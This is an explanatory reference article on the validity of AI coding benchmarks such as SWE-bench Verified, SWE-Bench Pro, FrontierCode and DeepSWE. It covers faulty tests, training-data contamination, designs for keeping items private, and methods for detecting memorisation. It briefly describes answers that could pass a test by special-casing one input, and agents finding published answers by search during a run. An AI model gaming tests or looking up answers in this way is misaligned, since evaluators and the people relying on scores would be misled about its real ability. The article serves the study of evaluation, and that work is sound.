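# Hidden test items and validity audits in coding benchmarks

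## What does a coding benchmark measure, and how can its score mislead?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems used to measure how well AI systems write software. Each problem, or item, consists of an instruction, some existing code, and tests. The system changes the code to carry out the instruction. A program called the grader then runs the tests on the result and returns pass or fail. The score is the pass rate, the share of items that the system passes.

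The most widely quoted family of coding benchmarks began with SWE-bench (SWE stands for software engineering), which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in October 2023. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 items that human reviewers had screened, followed in August 2024. SWE-Bench Pro, which keeps some of its items unpublished, came out in September 2025, and a repaired edition, SWE-Bench Pro V2, in October 2026. The best model in the first SWE-bench paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the items, and by February 2026 the top score on Verified was 80.9%.

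OpenAI, which had organised the screening for Verified, abandoned the benchmark that same month. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests, and models that had already learned some of the answers. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after an audit put the share of broken items in Pro at roughly 30%.

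Coding benchmark scores can also inform safety decisions. OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, whose risk levels bear on which models the company may deploy and with what safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), SWE-bench was then one of several evaluations for the "Medium" risk level in the model autonomy category. For that purpose, a score that is too low is at least as bad as one that is too high, because it can hide an ability that should trigger precautions. OpenAI's complaint about the original SWE-bench was that it made models look weaker than they were.

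### One item from start to finish

Django is a free framework for building websites in the programming language Python. Its code is in a public repository, which stores all of a project's files and the history of changes to them. A small bug that a user reported there became the SWE-bench item django-11099.

Django checks new usernames against a pattern that allows letters, digits and a few symbols. The pattern ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches the end of the text but also matches just before a line break at the end. As Grosse pointed out in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, this let through usernames with a trailing line break. Grosse suggested replacing the pattern's opening `^` and closing `$` with the stricter `\A` and `\Z`. The contributor who took on the bug found that `^` and `\A` behave identically in this setting, so the final fix changed only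 the closing marker, on one line in each of two username checks.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) build each test item in *SWE-bench* from a past issue and its fix. The instruction is the text of the issue, a bug report or feature request, plus any comments that predate the first version of the fix, since later comments might give the solution away. The code is the repository exactly as it stood before the fix. The human fix arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and merge. The researchers split the pull request into changes to the program, which become the reference solution, or gold patch, and changes to test files, which supply the tests.

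The makers then run those tests before and after applying the reference solution. Tests that fail before and pass after are called fail-to-pass tests, and they check whether the answer resolves the issue. For the username bug, the natural fail-to-pass test checks that a name ending in a line break is rejected. It fails on the old code, which accepts the name, and passes on the new code, which rejects it. Tests that pass both times are called pass-to-pass or regression tests, and they check that the answer has not broken something else, such as accepting ordinary usernames. The median SWE-bench item has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests.

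The system under evaluation sees the instruction and the old repository, but not the reference solution or the tests. Much of the work is finding where to edit, since the repositories average 438,000 lines of code and the reference solutions edit about 33 of them.

Grading starts from a clean copy of the old repository. The grader installs the project, adds the test files, applies the system's changes and runs the tests. Every fail-to-pass and regression test has to pass, and there is no partial credit. If the changes cannot be applied, even after an automatic attempt to repair their formatting, the answer scores zero.

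The grader does not compare the answer with the reference solution line by line. Grosse's original suggestion and the merged fix differ in their text but do the same thing, so tests of behaviour treat them alike. A wrong answer can look just as plausible as a right one. Jimenez and colleagues give an example from sphinx-8713, an item from the documentation generator Sphinx. The bug was a heading that came out badly formatted when a certain setting was on. The model found the right function but rewrote it as if the setting were always on. A test that turned the setting off caught the mistake.

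A pass rate on SWE-bench measures how often a system can make a well-described repair to one of twelve popular Python projects. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that reviewers expected an experienced engineer to need less than an hour for about 90% of the Verified items, and that nearly half of the items come from Django. The system being tested includes both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and working environment. On a 300-item subset called SWE-bench Lite, OpenAI reported GPT-4 scores ranging from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness.

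### Where the items came from

SWE-bench started with 93,139 pull requests from twelve projects. It kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed test files. Running the tests eliminated most of these, because either the project would not install or no test went from failing to passing. SWE-bench also excluded items whose tests appeared to call functions that the fix had introduced, since nobody could guess the names. That left 2,294 items.

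The process appealed partly because it needed little human labour. But it checked each set of tests against only the original code and the reference solution, requiring that the original fail at least one test that the reference solution passed. This did not show how the tests would treat a solution written by someone who had never seen the reference fix.

Some benchmark tasks reject reasonable solutions. In scikit-learn-14520, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that a function ignored one of its options and asked whether they were missing something. The developers decided to phase the option out, so the test checks for a deprecation warning with one exact wording. They had settled on that wording in a discussion that the system being tested cannot see. A sensible repair that made the option work would fail.

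To remove such items, OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen ones. Three reviewers independently rated each item from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded an item if any reviewer gave it a 2 or higher on either question. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the items for unclear instructions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including items with other problems, OpenAI discarded 68.3%. It said the filter was probably overzealous but preferred it that way. To build the final set of 500, it kept as many of the longer remaining tasks as it could and chose the rest at random.

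GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified, in each case with the best harness tried. Part of the increase comes from an easier mix of items. But average scores also rose among items of similar estimated difficulty, as we would expect if the filter had removed impossible items and not just hard ones.

The review's rubric covered tests that reject good answers but not tests that accept bad ones, which reviewers could report only in a free-text field for other problems.

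### What counts as a valid item

In the rest of this reference, an item is valid if every answer that satisfies the instruction passes and every other answer fails. Satisfying the instruction includes meeting the unstated requirement that the rest of the program keep working.

An item can break this standard in two ways. Its grader may fail a correct answer, as with scikit-learn-14520, and this false rejection lowers the score. The grader may also pass an incorrect answer, which is a false acceptance and raises the score. Brand and Denain warn of false acceptances when they observe that code can pass the tests and still introduce new bugs. If the instruction is too vague to settle which answers satisfy it, the standard can't be applied, and the tests end up enforcing one of several possible readings.

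Almost no finite set of tests can meet the standard if it is taken literally. OpenAI presented one item, from the Python algebra library SymPy, as a model of good quality. A function crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1), and the new test checks that this expression now gives the right result. The reviewer gave the test the best possible rating. Yet an answer would also pass if it recognised this one expression and returned the expected output, leaving the bug in place for every similar expression. This matters only if some system submits such an answer. Jarmak argues more generally that an item's quality is relative to the candidates it has to grade, and that a test that looks reasonable in isolation can fail on an implementation its writer never imagined. An item that was sound enough for the systems of 2024 may therefore not be sound for later ones.

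A little arithmetic shows why the two errors do not simply cancel out. Let *c* be the share of items on which a system's answer is really correct, *r* the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and *a* the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. The pass rate is then

*p* = *c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*a*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 10% and *a* is 5%. A weak system that solves 20% of the items correctly would score 22%, while a strong system that solves 90% would score only 81.5%. Even a perfect system would score only 90%. Real error rates vary by item and by system, but false rejections generally matter more as systems improve.

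### How answers reach the system

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a system might get the answer from somewhere else instead of working it out from the instruction and the code.

An item is exposed in training when the item or its solution was in the text the model learned from. The username bug is an example. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the item's identifier, the model produced the two-line fix, including the correct line numbers.

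Retrieval at test time means the system finds a published answer while working on the item, for instance through a web search. Yang and colleagues ran 40 searches about 20 items from SWE-bench Verified. Seven searches led directly to the solution and another 23 to part of it. Answers could therefore be found by searching, but this doesn't establish that any system under evaluation found them.

The last route is leakage through the harness, the software around the model, which can put the solution or information about the hidden tests into the model's prompt, examples or tools. The same researchers examined nine setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents across several benchmarks, and confirmed such leaks in four. Two of the four were for coding benchmarks, SciCode and USACO. They could neither confirm nor rule out a leak in the SWE-bench setup.

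Exposure in training, retrieval during the run and a harness leak all raise a score, unless the system would have solved the item anyway. Each needs its own evidence. Showing exposure in training depends on what was public before the model's training data ended, showing retrieval depends on what the system could reach and did reach during the run, and showing a harness leak depends on the particular version of the software.

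Leaked answers can also mask faulty tests. In django-14725, the tests depend on a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the instruction does not explicitly require. A system working from the instruction alone would probably fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from later Django releases, so a pass on an item like this is better evidence of memory than of coding skill.

### Hidden tests are not held-out items

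Hidden tests prevent little of this. The tests in SWE-bench are hidden only in that the harness does not show them to the system during the run. The public SWE-bench dataset includes both the tests and the reference solution, which has a note beside it that reads "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem". Django's published source code also contains the corrected username pattern, because the project had to release the fix to its users.

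Hiding the tests stops a system from writing code to fit them while it works, but it doesn't help when a model read the solution in training or an agent can search the web. Those cases call for held-out items, which the makers don't publish at all. A benchmark can also publish only part of each item. For SWE-bench Multimodal, a variant with screenshots, the SWE-bench download leaves the solution and test fields empty for the 500 items in the test split. This keeps the benchmark's copy of the answers private, but if an item comes from a public project, the original fix stays in that project's history as long as the project is online.

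## How do benchmarks keep their items out of training data?

Benchmark makers can withhold their own files, but not the public history of the project a fix came from, which also contains the answer. Their designs differ mainly in how they deal with that public copy. Some use projects whose code AI companies might avoid training on, or code that was never public. Others pay people to write changes that no project has published, or collect fixes that are newer than the model. The approach that takes the least work is to leave everything public and rely on AI developers to filter it out of their training data.

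### Splitting the items: SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. It has 1,865 items from 41 repositories, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divide into three sets:

| Set | Items | Where the code comes from | Who can see the items | Does Scale publish scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
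| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Anyone | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Scale | No |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Scale | Yes |

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* builds each item from two consecutive commits, or saved versions of a project. It splits the difference between them into tests and a reference solution, much as SWE-bench does with a pull request. It accepts a pair of commits only if the change fixes a bug or adds a feature and has both fail-to-pass and regression tests.

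Professional engineers then build an environment in which the project installs and its tests run. The team runs the tests several times against the reference solution and drops any item whose tests do not pass every time. Human reviewers also remove tests that are irrelevant to the task or too broad. Items left with no tests are also dropped.

Commit messages are often terse or missing, so people write the instructions for each item. These include a problem statement written like a bug report or feature request, a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on particular names, a description of the interface. One item comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue. The task is to look up books in Google Books when Amazon has no record of them. The requirements give the new function's name, `stage_from_google_books`, and specify that the code should log a warning and skip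 the book if Google returns more than one match.

These additions address the problem with scikit-learn-14520, where the test required a wording that no solver could know. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public items with the requirements and interface but 8.4% with the problem statement alone, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid answers. Some of it may instead come from losing the list of functions to write, which is also a partial plan for the solution. With the additions, the instructions are more detailed than what a working developer usually gets.

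The items are also larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 need a change of only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues excluded edits of ten lines or fewer, and the average reference solution changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. No repository contributes more than 100 items, so a model can't score well through familiarity with one project, as it might with Django on Verified.

Scale withholds the held-out set's instructions and its choice of items, so nobody outside the company can tune a system to them. But the fixes are in the public histories of 12 open-source projects, so they could have been in a model's training data. The code itself is private only for the 276 commercial items, which come from codebases that Scale bought from startups and can't release for legal reasons.

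Models do worse on the commercial set. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% on the public items to 17.8%, and GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. In its launch announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), Scale AI took the drop to show that private code measures generalisation more realistically. But the comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from memorisation, because startup code may be harder to work with. Deng and colleagues themselves point to the difficulty of navigating enterprise codebases.

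The held-out set would make a fairer comparison, since Scale built it to mirror the public one. A model that did much better on the public items than on the held-out ones would probably have benefited from the public items' release. But the comparison would not show whether the model had been trained on the original projects, because both sets come from public code.

### Does a copyleft licence keep code out of training?

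Every project in the public and held-out sets has a copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL). A copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes software built on the code to release that software under the same terms. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let companies reuse code in closed products with few conditions.

Deng and colleagues argue that permissively licensed code is a prime candidate for training data, while a company that sells a closed model has a legal reason to exclude copyleft code. They say this barrier makes the benchmark's content "unlikely" to appear in such a company's training set. The launch announcement went further, describing the benchmark as "code that models haven't been trained on".

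Some programmers discussing the benchmark online doubted that AI companies paid any attention to licences. Another pointed out that licence terms make no difference if courts treat training as fair use. One of the benchmark's authors replied with a much weaker but more defensible claim than the announcement had made, saying that the copyleft rule was a best attempt at protecting the public set and part of the tradeoff for having an open set at all. The author pointed to the commercial set for true decontamination, though that set would become vulnerable as soon as Scale released it.

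Even a company that tries to respect the licences may train on the public items' code by accident. *AgentSeal*, an audit of how widely that code circulates, points out that public code spreads through forks, mirrors and copies bundled into other projects. A filter that removes the original repository may miss these copies. The audit measures only whether the code was available to train on, not whether any model memorised it.

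More direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which tested whether models had memorised SWE-Bench Pro before recommending it in February 2026. It found some contamination, but the cases were much rarer and milder than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution word for word. The licences may partly explain this, but a hundred-line change is also harder to reproduce from memory than a one-line fix to Django, and Pro had been public for only five months.

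### Keeping all the items private: FrontierCode and GDPval

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode in June 2026 and does not currently plan to publish its tasks. Lu, Pan and colleagues (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026) recruited more than 20 open-source maintainers to build 150 tasks from their own repositories. Each task took over 40 hours, for a total of at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

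The maintainers drew the tasks from chains of several pull requests and from free-form requests. The system gets a description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, along with the project's general rules on testing and style. It passes only if the maintainer would merge its change.

Cognition has published one example, from a C++ project. The system has to create a helper that prints warnings and use it everywhere the program issues a warning. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line of a multi-line warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but the answer failed because if someone later changed the helper to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of these warnings would go there.

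The grader combines tests with a list of criteria, some of which a language model judges. If an answer misses any criterion that would stop a maintainer from merging it, it scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many criteria it meets, weighted by importance. A language model can adapt the tests to the function names or error messages in the answer, so that good answers aren't rejected over superficial differences. The task's author also checks the grader by trying to get a deliberately bad solution accepted and by submitting a valid but unusual one to see whether it fails.

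Keeping the tasks private hides the descriptions, criteria and reference solutions, but not what the open-source projects have already published. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the October edition, 80% of the reference solutions differ from the original pull request, up from 60% in the first edition. These differences may make a memorised fix less useful, although Cognition made the changes to fix flaws, not to counter memorisation. In one case, an automated audit found a security hole in the project's own code.

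Some answers can still be found. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an intermediate edition gives a score of zero to runs in which the model consulted sources containing the solution.

Because these items are secret, outsiders have to take Cognition's word for their quality. The June announcement describes the benchmark's 81% improvement over others as a reduction in false acceptances in one place and a reduction in all grading errors in another. If the items were public, anyone could rerun the analysis and find out which is right. Cognition also competes on its own benchmark. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports 50.0% for the company's new model on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

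GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, is also privately written. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built its tasks from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years' experience. The answers are work products of the kind a professional would deliver, and trained reviewers grade each one as a whole. In its February 2026 post on Verified, OpenAI cited this approach as a model for future benchmarks because private authorship reduces exposure, but acknowledged that the approach takes a lot of resources.

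Writing tasks privately protects them only until they are published, and OpenAI has released 220 of the GDPval tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, bases its results on those 220. It also introduces 83 new tasks from the data company Snorkel AI, which take experts a median of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval. The package prepared for release includes the experts' finished work, which will let other researchers check and extend the results but will also make the new answers available to anyone who trains a model.

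### Writing changes that no project has made: DeepSWE

Datacurve, another training-data company, built DeepSWE's 113 tasks on real code from 91 open-source repositories in five programming languages, but invented the changes that models must make. Epoch AI notes that the tasks are "never upstreamed", meaning that nobody submits the solutions to the public projects. When DeepSWE came out, a model might have known the surrounding code, as a human contributor would, but could not have read the answer in the project's history.

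In AI Engineer's *DeepSWE* (2026), a conference talk published with notes, Datacurve engineer James Shi describes how the company finds people to write its tasks. Software engineers compete to create challenges on Datacurve's platform. Many of them maintain or regularly contribute to the projects they write tasks for, so they can propose a change that makes sense there and judge whether the project would accept it. Datacurve looks for active repositories with more than 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and asks experts to confirm that people really use the software. The median repository supplies one task.

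DeepSWE has no existing pull requests to take tests from, so it has to write the tests as well. This is extra work, but it avoids tests shaped by one particular fix. For example, if the task is to write a function that can run a piece of code either immediately or in the background, the tests can call the function both ways and check the results, whatever its internal parts are called. DeepSWE can therefore use shorter instructions, averaging about 2,200 characters compared with more than 4,500 for SWE-Bench Pro. Its reference solutions are still long, averaging 668 lines.

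The invented tasks are less representative of everyday work. Shi acknowledged that DeepSWE has too little bug-finding and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), although both take up much of an engineer's time. Some of the instructions also still hint at how to solve the task.

DeepSWE's protection against training lasts only until its release. The current download, Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, includes the tests and reference solutions along with the instructions. By June 2026, an online guide, *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, described each of the 113 tasks and how the grader checks it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* gives the benchmark's licence as Apache 2.0, one of the permissive licences that Deng and colleagues singled out because material released under them is likely to end up in training data. DeepSWE is a clean test for a model whose training data ends before the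 release, but a later model may have been trained on the answers.

In exchange, anyone can inspect the items. The Stanford lab has also released 36,289 results on individual items from 68 systems, so other researchers can look for tasks that strong systems fail and weak ones pass.

### Using problems newer than the model

A model can't have learned an answer that became public after its training data ended. Benchmarks can use this fact without writing new problems or hiding old ones, if they record when each item became public and keep collecting newer items.

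LiveCodeBench (2024) applies the idea to programming contests. Each problem carries its release date, so an evaluator can score a model only on contests held after the model's training cutoff. Contests produce a steady supply of new problems with thorough tests, but the problems are self-contained puzzles, very different from fixing a bug in someone else's large codebase.

SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, both from 2025, collect recent GitHub issues. Both automate the slow step of getting each project to install and run its tests. This makes new items quick to add, but it allows less of the human review that SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierCode depend on.

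Training cutoffs are also less exact than they look, because a company may state when its main training data ends and then use newer text in later stages. Comparing an item's date with the model's release date, as SWE-rebench does, is safer but rules out more items.

The K Prize, a contest for open models launched by the Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski, builds its test after entrants have submitted their complete systems. The organisers freeze the entries and take the test items from GitHub issues that appear later, so entrants can't train on the answers. The first round closed to entries in March 2025, and the winning system solved 7.5% of the items. Leading systems were scoring around 75% on SWE-bench Verified at the time, but they did not face the contest's limits on models and hardware, so contamination can't explain the whole gap. The format also requires entrants to hand over a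 working system, which companies with closed models are unlikely to do.

Old and new problems can lead to different conclusions. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) retested ten techniques for improving the quality of AI-written code. On HumanEval+, an extended version of a 2021 set of 164 short problems, almost every technique lowered the share of correct answers for the two models that did best without them, in one case by 9.94 percentage points. Kadam also tested the techniques on LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder benchmark based on programming contests, using only contests held after every tested model's training cutoff. None of the techniques made a clear difference to correctness on those problems.

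Kadam concludes that much of the damage was specific to HumanEval+, which is probably contaminated. Memorisation would fit this pattern, since pushing a model away from a memorised answer could easily make its answers worse. But the strongest models were also close to a perfect score on HumanEval+, so their scores had much more room to fall than to rise.

Kadam's experiment shows that LiveCodeBench Pro still had recent enough problems for a study in 2026. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench are both meant to add items regularly, but a particular score is free of contamination only if the items behind it are newer than the model. Each update also changes the test, so scores may rise from one month to the next only because the new items are easier.

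### Marking and locking the files

The remaining methods leave the items available to people but try to keep them away from the software that gathers training data. A canary string is a long random code that appears nowhere else on the web. The benchmark's makers put it in every file, and AI developers search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests that a Google-led group released in 2022, popularized the practice.

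A canary is easy to add, but it only works if developers filter their training data for it correctly. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that GPT-4's training data had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, and it left the benchmark out of its reported results.

Even a careful developer will miss copies that lack the canary string. Someone who describes an item on a blog or pastes its solution into a forum probably won't include the string. The original project's code doesn't contain it either, and developers have good reason to train on that code.

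Password-protected encryption also guards against automated collection, because a program that gathers web pages will pick up an encrypted archive as meaningless data. CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, encrypts its test items and gives the password in its public instructions, so anyone who wants the items can open the file in a minute. If someone then posts the decrypted items elsewhere, the encryption no longer protects them.

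In its February post, OpenAI recommended password protection and "strict adherence to canary strings". Both are sensible additions to any of the other designs, but they are a poor substitute for private items when a developer is careless or has a reason to cheat.

| Design | Secrecy | Cost | Realism | Can outsiders check the items? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split sets (SWE-Bench Pro) | Strong for the 276 commercial items; the fixes behind the other 1,589 are public | High: engineers build environments, experts write instructions, and Scale buys private code | High: real changes, but unusually detailed instructions | Only the 731 public items |
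| Unpublished items (FrontierCode and the unreleased part of GDPval) | Strong for instructions and grading criteria; FrontierCode's source projects may contain related fixes | Very high: more than 40 hours per FrontierCode task | High: experienced professionals base the tasks on their own work | No, apart from published examples |
| Newly written changes (DeepSWE) | Strong until release, then none | High: authors write the task, solution and tests | Fairly high: real projects, invented changes | Yes, all of them |
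| Items newer than the model (LiveCodeBench, SWE-rebench, SWE-bench-Live, K Prize) | Strong for models that predate the items; expires as new models arrive | Low per item, but collection never ends | Ranges from contest puzzles to real GitHub issues | Yes, once the organisers publish them |
| Canary strings and passwords (BIG-bench, CORE-Bench) | Weak: depends on developers' cooperation | Very low | No effect | Yes |

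## How can one tell that a model has seen the items?

The direct way is to search the training data. Prathifkumar et al. (2025) describe a study that used a program to search the training data of the coding model StarCoder for SWE-bench material, after which experts checked the matches by hand. The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. They can compare a model's scores on public and hidden items, or test whether the model can produce details of an item that weren't in its prompt.

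### Comparing public and hidden scores

A model that has memorised answers to public items should do better on them than on equally hard items it has never seen. But two sets of equal difficulty rarely produce exactly the same pass rate, because luck affects which items end up in each set. The standard error measures how large a difference luck typically produces. For pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on separate sets of *n*₁ and *n*₂ items, the standard error of the difference is

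SE = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂].

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public items and 276 commercial ones, which come from private startup code. If a model passes half the items in each set, the standard error of the gap between its two pass rates is √(0.25/731 + 0.25/276), or about 3.5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than twice the standard error about one time in twenty, so by the usual convention a gap under about 7 points is indistinguishable from chance.

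A model can memorise many fixes and still show a gap of less than 7 points. Seven per cent of the public set is 51 items, so if the model could have solved half of its memorised items anyway, it would have to memorise about 100 fixes before the gap reached 7 points.

The formula also assumes that items are independent, as Scale does when it calculates the margins of error on its leaderboard. But items from the same repository tend to be similar in difficulty. Deng and colleagues found some repositories where every model solved less than 10% of the items and others where certain models solved more than half. The public set draws on only 11 repositories and the commercial set on 18.

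The standard correction multiplies each of the two terms under the square root by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per repository and *ρ* is the correlation between items from the same repository. Nobody has published *ρ* for SWE-Bench Pro, but even a value of 0.05 would raise the standard error to 5.5 points and the threshold to about 11.

The launch results for SWE-Bench Pro include six model settings run on both sets with a 50-turn limit. The last column uses the simple formula, without the correction for repositories.

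| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap (points) | Chance threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 | 2.7 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on the commercial items than on the public set, by more than chance would easily explain. Harder code in the commercial items would produce the same gap, so the gap isn't evidence of contamination. A model that looked up answers during the run would also do better on the public set, even if it hadn't seen them in training.

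The gap between a model's scores on the public and commercial sets can look much larger than it is if the runs had different limits. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap is 8.5 points when both sets are run with similar limits. Comparing its commercial score with its 42.7% on Scale's public leaderboard gives a gap of 34 points, but the leaderboard run allowed 250 turns and had no spending limit.

Newer models still do worse on the commercial set. Morph, which sells AI coding services, copied the scores from both of Scale's leaderboards in September 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% on the public items and 43.4% on the commercial ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.9% and 47.1%. Both models used the same harness on the same two sets, so a general difference in difficulty should have affected them both. GPT-5.4's larger drop is a reason to investigate it further, but it doesn't prove contamination, since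 some models may cope better than others with unfamiliar code.

The gap between scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro is even harder to interpret. When Scale launched Pro, it reported that leading models scored over 70% on Verified but about 23% on Pro's public items. Both sets come from public code, so this isn't a comparison of seen and unseen material. Pro's fixes are also much longer, and its items cover several programming languages, while Verified covers only Python.

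Loosening the limits on the Pro runs also raised scores substantially. With 250 turns and no spending limit, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 17.6% to 42.7% on the same public items, and GPT-5 at high reasoning rose from 25.9% to 41.8%. Neither model had memorized any more of the items in these runs than in the restricted ones. In the restricted runs, 72.8% of GPT-5's failures ended without an answer, mostly because it had trouble using its tools.

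If Scale published scores for the 858 held-out items, the comparison would be fairer and more precise. At a 50% pass rate, the standard error of the gap would be 2.5 points, so a 5-point gap would be distinguishable from chance before any correction for repositories.

### Questioning models about the answers

The other approach is to prompt the model for details about an item that could have come only from training. In the study behind its February 2026 withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to do this with GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each item, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the identifier, the instruction, the reference solution and the tests, and then 15 turns to draw out such details.

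GPT-5 could vary its questions and the other model's general instructions. It could also write the first words of the other model's reply (prefilling). After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the item had appeared and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 could adapt its next question to what had worked so far.

When a case was rated strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI's researchers then manually reviewed the strong examples they published. They had chosen the three models to exclude reasoning models, but acknowledged that the three probably differ in ability, which makes it risky to rank them by how much they recalled.

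One example is django-11451, where Django searched its database for a user even when a login attempt contained no username. GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the item's identifier and a hint that Django "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and produced the two lines that the fix had added. Those lines stop the login if either the username or the password is missing, although the hint contained nothing about passwords.

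OpenAI describes this as the exact reference solution, but GPT-5.2 put the two lines in the wrong place. The real fix adds them after code that checks whether the username was supplied under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put them before that code, so its version would reject a login that supplied an email address this way. The model had clearly learned something about the fix, but this answer might well have failed the tests.

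The Claude example is weaker evidence. GPT-5 described a change to the astronomy library Astropy and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to quote a comment and the lines below it that the change had affected. Claude quoted them word for word, but the fix only deleted those lines, so they were in the old code that every system sees when it works on the item. Claude had memorised part of Astropy, and GPT-5 had already told it what the change did.

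Gemini's recall of the username fix from its identifier alone is the most convincing of the three. In the bug report, Grosse had suggested changing both the opening and closing markers, but Gemini changed only the closing one. This suggests that it remembered the accepted solution and not just the bug report.

OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. While working on the item with the `edit_only` parameter, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". OpenAI traced this remark to the model's knowledge of Django's release notes.

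But release notes are ordinary documentation, so a programmer who had used a later version of Django would have had the same advantage without having seen SWE-bench. Models can also guess a missing name if it follows a common convention, as OpenAI concedes about another item. The 31 passes are good evidence that GPT-5.2 used knowledge from outside the instructions or guessed unusually well, but they do not show that it had memorised 31 reference solutions.

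### What if the questioner gives the answer away?

GPT-5 had the answers, so its questions could reveal them without quoting them. Each question narrows the possibilities, and after several hints a capable model may work out a fix it has never seen. With 15 turns, it also has many chances to make a lucky guess. The risk is greatest for one-line fixes, because there is little to guess. OpenAI's second judge looked for such leaks, but it was also a model and had to decide how much help was too much.

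A control group would have made the results easier to interpret. OpenAI could have run the same questioning on fixes made after the models' training data ended. Any "strong" cases among those would be false alarms, and their frequency would show how many to expect on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported neither such a control nor the number of Verified items with strong contamination. Its examples are good evidence that models remember some items, but they don't show how many.

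In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced the risk of leaks by having people reveal only the original issue text. Experts divided each issue into small pieces, from general to specific. The model started with the item's identifier and a few of these pieces, and it had no access to the code, the fix or the tests. After each round, the experts compared its reply with the hidden fix, counting only details that had not yet appeared in the prompt, and decided whether to reveal more.

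Chen and colleagues found what they call clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of Verified items for every model they tested. More than 18% reached the highest level, at which the model produced actual lines of the fix or details of the tests. The 65% also includes items where the model named only the right file, a relevant function or the general idea of the repair, which a good programmer can sometimes infer from a bug report. The experts questioned the models only about Verified items, so it is unclear how often the same procedure would indicate leakage for fixes that a model had never seen.

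### Does the model remember the fix or just the project?

An earlier study, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025), compared benchmark items with other material. It gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, then asked which file needed to change. The models could not see the code or the list of files.

OpenAI's o3 model found the right file for 76% of the 500 SWE-bench Verified items and 69% of 200 other items from the original SWE-bench. It did so for 59% of 217 mostly newer issues from the same projects and 55% of 245 issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch. Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised particular benchmark items and are also unusually familiar with the projects in SWE-bench.

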